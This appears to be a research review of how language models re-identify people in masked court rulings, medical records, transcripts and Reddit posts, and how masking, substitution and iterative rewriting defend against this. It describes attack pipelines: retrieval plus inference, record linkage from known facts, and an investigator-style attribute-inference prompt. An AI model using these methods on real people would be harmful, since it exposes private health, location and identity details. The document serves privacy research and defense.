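1. GPT-3.5 summarized the ruling, keeping details that a newspaper might mention.
2. A search program found the five article excerpts closest in meaning to the summary.
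3. GPT-4 read the summary and the excerpts and named the person.

GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, and GPT-3.5 identified four when it did the last step. Without the articles, no model identified any of them. The result shows that a model can combine clues from several articles. It doesn't give a success rate for court rulings in general, because Nyffenegger and colleagues chose cases they knew could be solved and collected the relevant articles themselves.

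In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) varied which background documents an attacker could search. For each masked detail, their attack searches these documents and gives the best passages to a model that fills the gap. It recovered up to 80 percent of masked details, and the share rose with more background documents.

In searches on European court rulings where the retrieved documents contained the masked text, the top passage included it 86 percent of the time when the collection had the original ruling and 38 percent when it didn't. Even the collection without originals included an invented news article, blog post and court report for each test case, so it represents an attacker who has good press coverage of the case.

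Their third collection was clinical notes about invented patients, whom no model could have read about in training. But the background documents included the patient records used to generate the notes. The experiment was therefore closer to Latanya Sweeney's search of the voter register than to a test of what a model can infer from masked text alone.

### Do these attacks show that masking fails?

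Ochs and Habernal argue that they don't, because in each case the attacker already had the answer or a source that contained it. The table shows where the answer could have come from and which attacks need more than the model's replies.

| Attack | Possible source of the answer | Token probabilities needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues | Fine-tuning on the originals | Yes |
| Meng and colleagues, Recollect and Rank | Fine-tuning on the originals | Yes |
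| Meng and colleagues, direct prompt | Fine-tuning on the originals | No |
| Patsakis and Lykousas | Public information about celebrities | No |
| Nyffenegger and colleagues, seven rulings | News articles in the prompt | No |
| Charpentier and Lison | Background documents, and probably training data | No, but the attacker trains several models |

One of the names that Charpentier and Lison recovered without the original ruling belonged to J. Wołąsiewicz, an agent of the Polish government. Ochs and Habernal point out that he appears as an official in other rulings by the same court, so his name was neither private nor hard to find. They also cite a 2022 attack by Morris and colleagues that identified some people from Wikipedia biographies with 95 percent of the words masked. With so little text left, memorization is a more likely explanation than inference.

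They also criticize the celebrity test for favoring the most famous people. One masked description is of an actress known for a film franchise, activism and outspoken feminism. The model correctly answered Emma Watson, but the description fits Angelina Jolie equally well. If it had been about Jolie, the same answer would have been wrong, and the same masked text would have looked safer.

The strongest evidence for their view is the GPT-2 experiment, in which success fell to zero when the model was trained on masked rulings. But Lukas and colleagues were studying what a company risks when it trains a model on private text, so memorization is the danger they set out to measure. Their results support masking text before training on it as well as before sharing it.

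The objection is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the risk to the people concerned. Ochs and Habernal write that the names in the seven Swiss cases were no longer private, because newspapers had published them. But a ruling can contain medical or family details that no newspaper printed, and linking it to a name exposes those too. Under European law, the test is whether someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, and searching the news is an obvious one. A court that masks a widely reported case should therefore assume that a model can find the name.

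Few patients in a hospital's unpublished notes have biographies online, and the notes should not be in any public model's training data. The 72.6 percent for celebrities therefore can't be used to estimate the hospital's risk. The failure on Swiss rulings doesn't show that the notes are safe either, because most of the models in that test were small and GPT-4 mostly returned refusals instead of guesses.

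### How contamination can look like an effect of size

A simple formula shows how much contamination can exaggerate the effect of size. Let c be the share of test details that appeared in the training data, m the share of those that the model memorized, and r the share of all other details that it can infer. The expected score is then

score = c × m + (1 − c × m) × r.

Suppose a small and a large model are equally good at inference, with r = 10 percent, but the small one memorizes 20 percent of what it has read and the large one 60 percent. The table gives their scores in percent.

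| Test details in the training data | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Half | 19 | 37 |
| All | 28 | 64 |

With full contamination the large model appears more than twice as dangerous, although on new text the two would do equally well.

In this formula, the score rises linearly with the share of test material in the training data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models and security, reports a similar result. The researchers trained models to find vulnerabilities in program code, and accuracy rose almost linearly as they added between 20 and 100 percent of the test set to the training data. The review also found data leakage problems in 57 percent of the papers it covered.

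Contamination can also make newer models look better. Nyffenegger and colleagues published their masked biographies online, and the European court rulings and Enron emails have been public for years. These texts, and any articles that discuss the answers, have had more time to enter the training data of a model released later. Its higher score might then reflect a larger c, even if m and r had not changed.

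One way to separate these effects is to compare how much size helps on familiar and unfamiliar text. In the Wikipedia experiment, the OPT models that Pang and colleagues fine-tuned improved with size on unseen passages too, so memorizing the passages can't explain the whole gain. None of the attacks on masked names makes this comparison across sizes, so they can't show how much of the larger models' advantage would remain on private text. Ochs and Habernal conclude that only truly private data can answer the question. For their tests, they chose Czech court announcements and personal travel videos that were very unlikely to be in any model's training data.

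## Masked documents the model had not read, and what removal tools leave behind

Ochs and Habernal tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on two collections of masked documents that it had almost certainly never read. It recovered 5.5 percent of the hidden details in one collection and 19.1 percent in the other. They trace many of the successes to details that the masking software had missed. The model recovered almost no names of private people. Other studies find that removal tools leave most of a record's content in place, so someone who already knows a few facts about a person may be able to find that person's record and learn more.

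### Documents no model was likely to have read

Ochs and Habernal first asked their institution's ethics board for permission to attack leaked documents containing real personal data. The board refused because the people in the leak had not consented and a published attack might expose people in texts that others had already released. It suggested synthetic data, but Ochs and Habernal consider this unreliable because the model that writes the texts and the model that attacks them may have similar biases. If both tend to produce "James Smith" as a typical American name, the attack can recover the name without using any information from the text. The researchers decided to use public documents that few people had seen.

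The first collection consists of 28 Czech court notices from October 2018, many of which give the addressee's name, birth date and home address. The courts delete the links to such notices within 30 days, but these files had stayed online, and Ochs and Habernal found them by chance. A company collecting training data would have had to find them during those 30 days. A translation model translated the notices into English sentence by sentence.

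The second collection contains transcripts of 41 personal travel videos uploaded to YouTube between August 6 and October 5, 2025. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on August 5, so the model cannot have trained on these transcripts. Each video had fewer than 100 views, so the model is less likely to have seen earlier videos from the same channel.

Presidio's pattern rules found details with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, and the language software spaCy found names, places and organizations. Ochs and Habernal replaced each detail with a numbered mask, gave the model one document at a time and allowed it three guesses per mask. A guess counted only if it matched the original wording exactly.

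| Type of detail | Court notices: masks | Recovered (%) | Videos: masks | Recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 294 | 11.9 | 747 | 19.4 |
| Organizations | 190 | 3.7 | 151 | 13.9 |
| People | 243 | 0.8 | 110 | 15.5 |
| Nationalities, religions, political groups | 2 | 0 | 102 | 29.4 |
| Dates and times | 23 | 0 | 4 | 25.0 |
| Phone numbers, emails, web addresses, other numbers | 53 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
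| All | 805 | 5.5 | 1,120 | 19.1 |

Two thirds of the masks in the videos hid places, so the 19.1 percent mostly reflects how easy it is to guess a travel destination. The 25 percent for dates is based on only four guesses, one of which was correct.

Recovery rates also varied widely between documents. The model recovered up to 36.4 percent of the masked details in a single court notice and up to 51.5 percent in a single transcript, but it recovered none in 11 of the 28 notices and 10 of the 41 transcripts.

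### One missed name, and many famous ones

One court notice repeated a sentence three times in which a named person confirmed that the copy was true. Presidio masked the name twice and missed it once, so the model only had to copy it into the two gaps. The 0.8 percent recovery rate for people works out to two of 243 masks, so these two may be the only masked names the model recovered from all 28 notices.

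Presidio doesn't link different mentions of the same person, so it can catch a name in one sentence and miss it in another. Searching the notice for every name already found would have prevented this leak. The success rate doesn't include the third mention, which anyone could read without a language model, because the test counts only details that the software masked.

In another notice, the model recovered two of twelve masked details, "Prague" and "District Court". For the person addressed, it suggested three very common Czech names, Jan Novák, Petra Svobodová and Martin Dvořák, none of which appears in the notices. Ochs and Habernal point out that such guesses create a paradox, because a real Jan Novák would count as more exposed than other people even though his name is so common.

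The names recovered from the videos mostly belonged to public or religious figures, such as Buddha and the Japanese novelist Murasaki Shikibu. The model failed to recover the names of video makers who introduced themselves. Presidio masks public and private names alike, so the 15.5 percent recovery rate for people is a poor measure of the risk to a private person.

### A family trip to New York

In one transcript, a family takes a friend on a three-day trip to New York. The software masked 17 details but left "I Love NY gift shop" and "giant billboards and crowds of people everywhere". The table shows some of the model's guesses.

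| Masked detail | Guesses | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, where the family is heading | New York City; NYC; Manhattan | No |
| Japan, where the friend comes from | Japan; South Korea; Australia | Yes |
| Times Square, about 20 minutes' walk from the hotel | Central Park; Times Square; Brooklyn Bridge | Yes |
| Times Square, where they saw a film advertisement | noon; afternoon; morning | No |
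| M&M's, a store that smelled of chocolate | M&M's World; Godiva; Lindt | No |
| Whole Foods, where they got dinner | Katz's Delicatessen; Joe's Pizza; Chinese restaurant | No |
| The speaker's name | Mom; Emily; Sarah | No |

The model got five of the 17 exactly right: New York three times, Times Square once and Japan once. Accepting "New York City" for New York and "M&M's World" for M&M's would raise this to seven. It probably guessed Japan because the family had noticed an advertisement for *Demon Slayer*, a Japanese animated film, which the model listed among its hints. It recovered none of the four masked personal names.

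The two main clues were "NY" and the description of billboards and crowds. Better software would have masked "NY" because it is a place name, but billboards and crowds are ordinary details that no list of personal information would include. The model could connect them with Times Square because it had learned about New York from other texts.

Ochs and Habernal treat this as a limitation because the model's training data covered the places, though not the transcripts. Their test therefore rules out memory of the documents but not general knowledge. A real attacker would have the same general knowledge, so the risk is real for anyone who wants to hide where they have been.

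Ochs and Habernal used only one model, so the two tests can't show whether larger or newer models recover more. They also used only one prompt, and they note that a better one might recover more. Running OpenAI's smaller model from the same family, gpt-oss-20b, on the same transcripts would be an easy first test of the effect of size.

### Finding a record from three known facts

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who already knows something about a person and wants to learn more. In its example, the attacker knows that Alice goes to a book club, lost her job as a physical therapist three months ago and likes to sleep in. A sanitized medical record mentions a weekly social gathering, a recent job loss and sleeping in. The attacker concludes that the record is Alice's and learns from it that she has started using marijuana.

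The test works as follows:

1. A language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, splits each original record into claims, which are single facts such as "she lost her job".
2. The attacker receives three randomly chosen claims about one person, reworded so that they no longer match the original text.
3. For each claim, a search program finds the closest match in meaning among the sanitized records. The record with the most matches wins.
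4. LLaMA compares the claims in the person's original record with the record the attacker found. It scores each claim from 1 (the same information) to 3 (no support).

Xin and colleagues rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and average them. An average of 0.26 means that 74 percent of the information is still available. To check the scoring, three of the researchers rated 580 claims by hand. The correlation between their ratings and the model's was 0.95 according to the paper's text and 0.92 according to its table.

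The 74 percent figure is for a commercial Microsoft Azure tool that replaces personal details with asterisks. The records came from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions, most of which describe a patient. The table compares the tool's output with the original text and with synthetic records written by a model trained on the originals. The last column shows how often LLaMA answered the exam questions correctly using the treated records. All figures are percentages.

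| Treatment | Information still available | Correct record found | Exam questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 92 | 69 |
| Azure's tool | 74 | 79 | 67 |
| Synthetic records | 48 | not applicable | 61 |
| Synthetic records with differential privacy, ε = 3 | 8 | not applicable | 41 |
| Patient description removed | not applicable | not applicable | 44 |

The untouched records scored only 85 percent on this measure, partly because the search sometimes picked the wrong record. Azure's tool lowered the score by 11 points, to 74 percent. Differential privacy protected the records far better, but the model then answered fewer questions correctly than it did with no patient description.

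### Does the 74 percent measure harm?

It doesn't measure harm directly, and for MedQA it couldn't, because the records are exam questions. Most of what the tool left behind was medical. When Xin and colleagues sorted the leaked information by topic, physical examinations and test results made up about 41 percent of it, and locations about 1 percent. Researchers need the medical details, and the exam score hardly fell because the tool kept them.

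A separate check found that Azure's tool had removed 99 percent of the personal details it was designed to remove. Azure's own software identified the details for this check, so the check could not reveal any that the software always misses. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of a privacy leak is "often blurry and context-dependent", and they don't judge whether each inference violates someone's privacy. Their measure gives a normal lung examination the same weight as drug use.

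The attack could still do serious harm if the records were real. Someone who recognized Alice's record would learn about her mental health and drug use, even if it contained no name. The danger depends on how often the attacker finds the right record, so the 79 percent figure is at least as important as the 74 percent figure.

That figure also depends on which facts the attacker knows. The search found the right record 62 percent of the time when given the first three claims in each record, which often state the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The rate rose to 82 percent with the last three claims, which are often details such as laboratory results. An acquaintance is more likely to know the first kind. The test also assumes that the person is in the collection, which a real attacker may not know.

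Xin and colleagues' results were more worrying on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Azure's tool again left 74 percent of the information. Location information leaked 203 times from the untouched conversations and 188 times after the tool had processed them. For health information, the number fell only from 160 to 148.

*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which tests removal tools on Malaysian data, uses a measure closer to personal harm. A record counts as re-identified if the attacker recovers a direct identifier, or recovers indirect identifiers that give an estimated chance of more than 20 percent of picking out the right person, which roughly means that fewer than five people fit the description. This measure ignores harmless medical details, but it could miss what happened to Alice, whose attacker already knew who she was and wanted to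 learn her secrets.

### Placeholders compared with invented substitutes

*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that runs on the user's computer and replaces personal details in a message with invented substitutes, instead of placeholders such as [PERSON], before sending it to a chatbot. The program then puts the original details back into the reply.

Jathanna gave Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, 100 messages with 196 personal details replaced, and told it which types of details had been replaced. Haiku recovered three of the details (1.53 percent) when placeholders hid them: one of 53 names and two of 17 places. It recovered none when invented substitutes hid them.

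The difference is too small to show that substitutes are safer. If the two methods protected equally well, all three differences would favor the same method a quarter of the time by chance. None of the 196 attempts against substitutes succeeded, but the true success rate could still be about 1.5 percent.

Jathanna argues that a larger model could not do better, because a substitute is random and unrelated to the original. The larger Claude Sonnet also recovered nothing in a trial of 20 messages. The argument is correct about the substitute itself, but the surrounding words can still reveal the original. Haiku recovered three details from those words when placeholders hid the originals. The same words surround the substitutes, so a larger model that ignores the substitutes might make better use of these clues.

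Jathanna accepts that context can identify someone, and gives the example of the only radiologist at a regional hospital. The test messages probably contained few such clues. Claude Sonnet had generated them with made-up personal details, so a name would usually have had little connection with the rest of the message.

In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on a larger scale. They replaced the same details with substitutes in one version and placeholders in another. They then marked one mention of a person and asked gpt-oss-120b to choose the right name from ten, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

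| Collection | Correct with substitutes (%) | Correct with placeholders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes (news and other texts) | 29.0 | 63.0 |
| European court rulings | 11.0 | 34.0 |
| German hospital letters | 8.5 | 12.0 |

Maier and colleagues suggest that the model remembered some of the original texts. OntoNotes is a widely copied research collection, the court rulings are public, and access to the hospital letters is restricted. The scores for placeholders follow the same order, highest for OntoNotes and lowest for the hospital letters. The model can recall the real person when it sees a placeholder, but a false name points it towards somebody else.

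This protection disappears if the attacker disregards the substitute names. When Maier and colleagues replaced every substitute in the court rulings with [PERSON], the result matched the placeholder version character for character, so an attacker could raise the success rate from 11 to 34 percent by doing the same. Telling the model about the substitution without changing the text raised it to 16.5 percent. Patsakis and Lykousas had found the same weakness with celebrities, when a new prompt let the model identify them despite the invented details.

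Substitutes may also help hide real names that the software missed. Such a name stands out among placeholders, but it can blend in with invented names if they look realistic. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026), a study of health data, warns that the output of Faker, a common generator of fake data, is easier to detect than real personal details because it is so typical. An attacker could use this difference to tell the real names from the invented ones. SurrogateShield generates its names with Faker, and Jathanna notes that Faker favors common Western names and US address formats.

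### Four hundred German hospital letters

Maier and colleagues used 400 German hospital discharge letters from the CARDIO:DE collection. They ran thirteen detection programs on the letters and replaced anything that at least one program flagged. This missed only one of 2,800 mentions of a person, but it also replaced about 13 percent of the words that were not identifiers.

They then tested whether an attacker could link a person's letters. The attacker builds a profile of the words around each person's name in some letters and looks for similar wording around the replaced names in others. A simple comparison of these words identified nobody. An attack trained on labelled examples ranked the right person first for about one of 138 queries (0.71 percent). Guessing at random among the 207 people would succeed 0.48 percent of the time, so the attack was no better than chance.

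This result is weak evidence of how safe real patients would be. The attack succeeded for only 2.73 percent of queries even on the unmodified letters. More than half of the people appear in only one letter, and discharge letters use much the same wording for everyone. The real names had also been removed from the letters before the study began, and Maier and colleagues had inserted new ones. The content of a letter therefore offered few clues to the name in it, which could also explain why gpt-oss-120b scored close to chance when choosing from ten names.

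The letters also still contained dates, which the researchers had chosen not to replace. A patient's admission and discharge dates could identify them to someone who knew when they were in the hospital. At least one identifier of the types the researchers did try to replace remained in 9.5 percent of the letters.

The Enron emails are a harder test because the same people appear in many messages. On the original emails, the simple attack ranked the right person first 72 percent of the time. After replacement, this fell to 0.93 percent, or 3.94 percent with training, compared with 0.03 percent for random guessing.

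Missed names made the simple attack on the emails much more successful. When the researchers replaced a detail only if at least two programs had flagged it, the share of names found fell from 99.1 to 83.1 percent. The number of names left visible rose from 152 to 1,816, and the attack's success rate rose from 0.93 to 5.09 percent. In *The Text Beside the Image*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Maier (2026) advises data owners to focus on finding more identifiers rather than on cleverer replacements.

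### What OpenAI's Privacy Filter finds

OpenAI released a detection model called Privacy Filter in April 2026. It is an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, so a hospital or company can use it without sending its documents to anyone else. It labels every token in a text in a single pass instead of writing a reply. According to its model card from OpenAI (2026), it detects eight types of detail:

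- names and usernames of private people
- addresses and other specific locations linked to a private person
- personal email addresses
- phone numbers
- private web addresses and IP addresses
- dates that identify someone, such as a birth date
- account numbers, including credit card and passport numbers
- passwords and other credentials

The list has no category for jobs, employers, nationalities or illnesses. The filter would leave the words "I run the only bakery" in Nora Whitfield's message even if it found everything it is designed to find. OpenAI says in its announcement that Privacy Filter is not an anonymization tool or a compliance certification, and recommends human review for sensitive medical, legal and financial documents.

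On a standard test, PII-Masking-300k, the filter found 98 percent of the personal information, but that can still leave many documents exposed. If a document contains 20 details and the filter has an independent 98 percent chance of catching each one, it has a 33 percent chance of missing at least one. In the Czech court notice, one missed name was enough to fill the other two gaps.

The filter did much worse in some of OpenAI's own stress tests. One test compared details on their own, such as a bare phone number, with the same details next to a clue, such as "this is my home landline number". The table shows the percentage of details the filter found in each case.

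| Type of detail | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 88.5 | 99.4 | 95.5 |
| Email addresses | 96.2 | 100 | 97.4 |
| Phone numbers | 31.8 | 91.9 | 57.4 |
| Addresses | 21.4 | 41.4 | 36.8 |

In one test, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later in the conversation. The filter recognized such numbers less often when they were farther from the clue. In a test of 13 languages, it found 92 percent of the details in Mandarin Chinese but only 80 percent in Hausa.

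On a set of synthetic legal and medical questions, further training on a tenth of the available examples raised the filter's F1 score from 54.5 percent to 96.2 percent. F1 combines the share of details found with the share of flagged details that are correct.

Organizations that can label their own examples may not need OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter on 32 datasets in 14 languages and compared it with XLM-RoBERTa, an older language model. XLM-RoBERTa outperformed the filter after training on about 500 labelled examples of synthetic English text, or about 1,000 of synthetic medical text.

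## Personal traits inferred from anonymized posts

Even after a tool removes every name from a text, the remaining words can reveal where the writer lives, how old they are or what they do for a living. GPT-4 guessed such traits from Reddit comments with 86.7 percent accuracy, and with 66.3 percent after a commercial tool had removed names, places, dates and numbers. Larger models guessed better on both real and synthetic comments. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date, and few researchers have published comparable scores for newer models.

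### The Reddit experiment

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments that 520 randomly chosen Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016, in forums where people often mention personal matters. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on inferring eight traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

The attack uses one prompt per person, containing all of that person's comments. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) includes an adapted version of the prompt. This version instructs the model to act as an expert investigator playing a guessing game, reason step by step about both content and language, and give three guesses per trait.

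GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5 percent of the traits, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2 percent. Llama-2 scored 66 percent with 70 billion parameters and 51 percent with 7 billion. The test covered 1,066 traits, so the 95 percent interval for that 15-point gap is about 11 to 19 points, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Staab and colleagues also see accuracy rise with model size across companies, but they had to rely on common estimates of size for the commercial models.

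Differences in how well the models followed instructions probably don't explain the gap either. Every model except GPT-4 often broke the required answer format, so the researchers had GPT-4 reformat the answers and read the remaining ones by hand.

The models also seem to have relied little on memory of the comments. Staab and colleagues gave them the beginnings of 720 longer comments and checked whether they could continue them. The close matches were text such as well-known jokes, web addresses and a paragraph of law, which appear in many other places. They could not run this check on Anthropic's models. The check detects only near-verbatim repetition, but an ordinary Reddit user's age or income is unlikely to be in a model's training data in any other form.

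### How the researchers decided what was true

The researchers labeled the Reddit users' traits themselves, without asking the users for the true answers. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and writing down the traits they could infer, and they rated from 1 to 5 how certain they were and how hard each inference was. They could see which forum each comment came from, which the models could not, and they could use a search engine for the hardest cases. The test used only labels with a certainty of at least 3.

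A guess counts as correct if it agrees with a careful human reader. A second researcher labelled about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first on 222 of the 246 labels that both were fairly sure of. Two people can still draw the same wrong conclusion from a misleading comment, and a model that draws it too is scored as correct.

The 85.5 percent also excludes every trait the researchers couldn't infer. The 1,066 labels average about two per person, out of eight possible. GPT-4 got about 911 right, or 22 percent of all possible traits for the 520 people. It may have correctly guessed others that no human reader could, but the test can't count those.

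Staab and colleagues also had GPT-4 infer the sex of 1,900 people from a collection of tweets, and it was right for 90.2 percent of them. The best program in a 2018 competition had reached 82.2 percent on a different sample from the same source after training on 3,000 labelled authors, whereas GPT-4 had no such training.

### A post that reveals a city without naming it

An invented example shows how a model can find a location in a text without place names:

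> My car needs washed, but if I move it I'll lose my spot, even with the chair out. And my aunt is already baking for the cookie table.

Clues in an anonymized post can together point to Pittsburgh even if each one fits several places. The phrase "needs washed", without "to be", is common in western Pennsylvania and some neighboring regions. People in several snowy American cities reserve parking spaces with chairs. Cookie tables, which are spreads of home-baked cookies at weddings, are a tradition in Pittsburgh and nearby Youngstown, Ohio.

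Bayes' rule shows how quickly such clues add up. About one American in 140 lives in the Pittsburgh area, so the odds start at 1 to 139. Suppose that people there are 20 times as likely as other Americans to write "needs washed", 5 times as likely to mention the chair and 50 times as likely to mention a cookie table. These ratios are invented. If the clues are independent, the odds become

(1 / 139) × 20 × 5 × 50 ≈ 36 to 1,

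or about 97 percent certainty. Without the cookie table, certainty falls to 42 percent. The true figures would be lower, because the clues overlap: someone from Youngstown might well write the same post.

To infer a writer's location from a post, a model needs local knowledge and the ability to recognize which details are relevant. In an example from Staab and colleagues, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter was in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

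Posts can reveal other traits, such as age, in similar ways. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), the writer remembers coming home from school in 2010 and watching the Asian Games, which suggests the writer is now about 28 to 33.

### Why deleting names doesn't stop the guessing

Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through Microsoft's Azure language service, which replaced the details it found with asterisks. They set it to remove places, people, organizations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money, even when its confidence was low. It also removed words for types of people, such as "husband". GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55 percent accuracy, down from about 86 percent on the original comments.

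The table shows GPT-4's accuracy (%) by difficulty for the five traits the tool was supposed to cover: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

| Difficulty for a human reader | Original comments | After Azure's tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 78.2 | 59.2 |
| 3 | 77.9 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 84.2 | 52.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2 | 61.5 |

The anonymization tool lowered accuracy most at level 1, where people often state the trait outright. At level 3, where inferring the trait takes more reasoning, accuracy fell by only 13.6 points. Level 4 inferences often depend on a fact that a person could look up, such as a local event, and the tool can remove the event's name. The level 5 figures come from only 13 labels, of which GPT-4 got nine right before anonymization and eight after.

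None of the clues in the Pittsburgh post is a name, number or date, so a tool that searches for those would leave the clues in place. Adding "chair" to its list would damage many texts and protect very few people, because the word is only a clue when combined with the others.

Counting deleted details can give a false impression of safety. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, give the example of a writer who was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is 25 now. A tool that removes one of the two ages has removed half the sensitive details, but the writer's current age is still easy to work out from the other. They therefore propose judging a tool by what a strong model can still infer from its output.

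### SynthPAI: the same test on invented people

The Reddit labels are sensitive personal data, so the researchers never published them, and nobody outside the group can repeat the test. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public substitute called SynthPAI. GPT-4 created 300 profiles, then wrote 7,823 comments as these people in 103 simulated Reddit discussions. It was instructed to reflect each person's profile without stating the traits.

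A person then reviewed every comment and labeled the traits a reader could infer from it. Yukhymenko and colleagues kept the 1,110 labels that matched the profile. Before this filtering, only 83 percent of the human labels matched, which suggests that some of the Reddit labels are wrong too.

The table compares GPT-4's accuracy on the two collections, in percent.

| Trait | Reddit | SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|
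| Sex | 97.8 | 92.8 |
| Place of birth | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 79.2 |
| Location | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Age (within five years) | 78.3 | 69.4 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Education | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Income | 62.5 | 66.7 |

GPT-4 again scored highest of the 18 models, at 76 percent overall, closely followed by Claude 3 Opus. Scores were about 10 percent lower than on Reddit. Yukhymenko and colleagues say this is because real people sometimes state their age, location and income in a single post, which the simulated users had been told not to do.

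Larger models did better in every family, including Llama-2, whose 13-billion-parameter version had done worse than the 7-billion one on scrambled Wikipedia passages. The models that were also used in the Reddit test ranked in the same order in both tests. Newer generations, such as Llama-3 and Claude 3, also improved on older ones.

After Azure's tool had processed the comments, GPT-4 still got about half of the locations right, much as it had on Reddit.

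Synthetic text is useful for comparing models, because the true answers are known and no real person is exposed, but it is much less reliable for estimating how many real people are at risk. GPT-4 wrote every comment, so a model with the same stereotypes could pick up clues that a real retired fisherman, for example, would never leave. Ochs and Habernal rejected synthetic data because of such shared biases. The biases can't be severe enough to change the ranking of models, since real comments produced the same order and GPT-4 scored lower on its own writing than on Reddit comments. They could still affect the results for individual traits.

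Forty people who tried to tell SynthPAI's synthetic comments from real ones were right 51.9 percent of the time, which is close to chance. However, they judged single comments, while an attacker sees a user's whole history. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that SynthPAI's users post less often than real Reddit users and write much shorter posts.

SynthPAI has also been public, answers included, since 2024, so contamination could inflate the scores of newer models.

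### Guessing and rewriting in turns

A model that can spot revealing details can also help to remove them. The method in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* uses two roles, which the same model can play:

1. A guesser reads the text, infers as many of the eight traits as it can and explains its reasoning.
2. A rewriter receives the text and the guesses, and removes or generalizes the words that led to them.
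3. The guesser tries again on the new version. The process ends when it can't infer any of the traits or after a fixed number of rounds.

In the Pittsburgh example, the guesser might base its guess on "cookie table", and the rewriter might change that phrase to "dessert". In the next round, the guesser might use "needs washed" instead.

Staab and colleagues tried this on 426 of the shorter Reddit profiles, using GPT-4 as the guesser, the anonymizer and the final attacker. The attacker's accuracy fell from 86.7 percent on the original comments to 45.3 percent after three rounds and 41.6 percent after five. Azure's tool lowered it only to 66.3 percent. When GPT-4 was repeatedly told to anonymize the text without seeing any guesses, five rounds protected the text less well than two rounds with a guesser.

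The rewriting removes some of the meaning. Fifty people rated 200 treated synthetic texts. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Treatment | Readable | Meaning preserved | Would serve as a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's tool | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| One round of rewriting | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Two rounds | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Three rounds | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Each round made the text safer but moved it further from what the writer had said. People still preferred it to Azure's output, which was full of asterisks, but they didn't judge text from the fourth and fifth rounds, which had presumably lost more of the original meaning. The method suits casual posts best. Staab and colleagues accept that legal documents and patient records may need plain masking, so that readers can be sure the remaining words are unchanged.

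The guesses that still succeeded were often vague. For people whose label was a city, GPT-4 was right 24.6 percent of the time after anonymization with Azure's tool and 1.3 percent after three rounds of rewriting. For people whose label was only a country, the figures were 59.2 and 46.1 percent. A country is harder to hide than a city, and Reddit has so many American users that "United States" is a good guess even without clues.

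Some other successes came from general expectations about people. If a post discusses shades of lipstick, a model will guess that the writer is a woman, even after the rewriter has removed every direct reference to the writer's sex. Staab and colleagues leave open whether this counts as an anonymization failure. Only changing the topic would prevent the guess, and the same guess would be wrong for a man who writes about lipstick.

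Larger models were better at this task too. Across five Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, each increase in size improved the balance between privacy and usefulness. Llama 3.1 70B nearly matched GPT-4, so users can get most of the benefit without sending private text to a company. Smaller models are less dependable. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that this kind of repeated rewriting can destroy a text's usefulness when a small local model does it. *GRASP* (2026) tries to fix this by using reinforcement learning to train a model to guess personal traits, rewrite the text and judge the result.

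### Does the rewriting hold against a stronger model?

Unlike differential privacy, repeated rewriting does not guarantee protection against a more capable attacker. It stops when one particular model can no longer infer personal traits from the text, but a better model might still be able to. If GPT-4 had never linked "needs washed" to western Pennsylvania, the phrase would remain in the text after every round.

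But a surviving clue doesn't always help much. With the invented ratios above, "needs washed" alone would raise the probability of Pittsburgh from 0.7 percent to about 13 percent, and no model could justify a higher estimate from that clue. The privacy risk comes from clues that are strong but obscure, or from many weak clues that a better model can combine.

Staab and colleagues checked their results with four other models as attackers. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B recovered less than GPT-4, so testing with a weak attacker makes a defense look better than it is. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Opus did about as well as GPT-4 for the first four rounds of rewriting. After the fifth, GPT-4 scored about 4 points lower than those two, probably because the rewriting had removed the clues it relied on. None of the four was clearly stronger than GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show how much a stronger attacker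 would recover.

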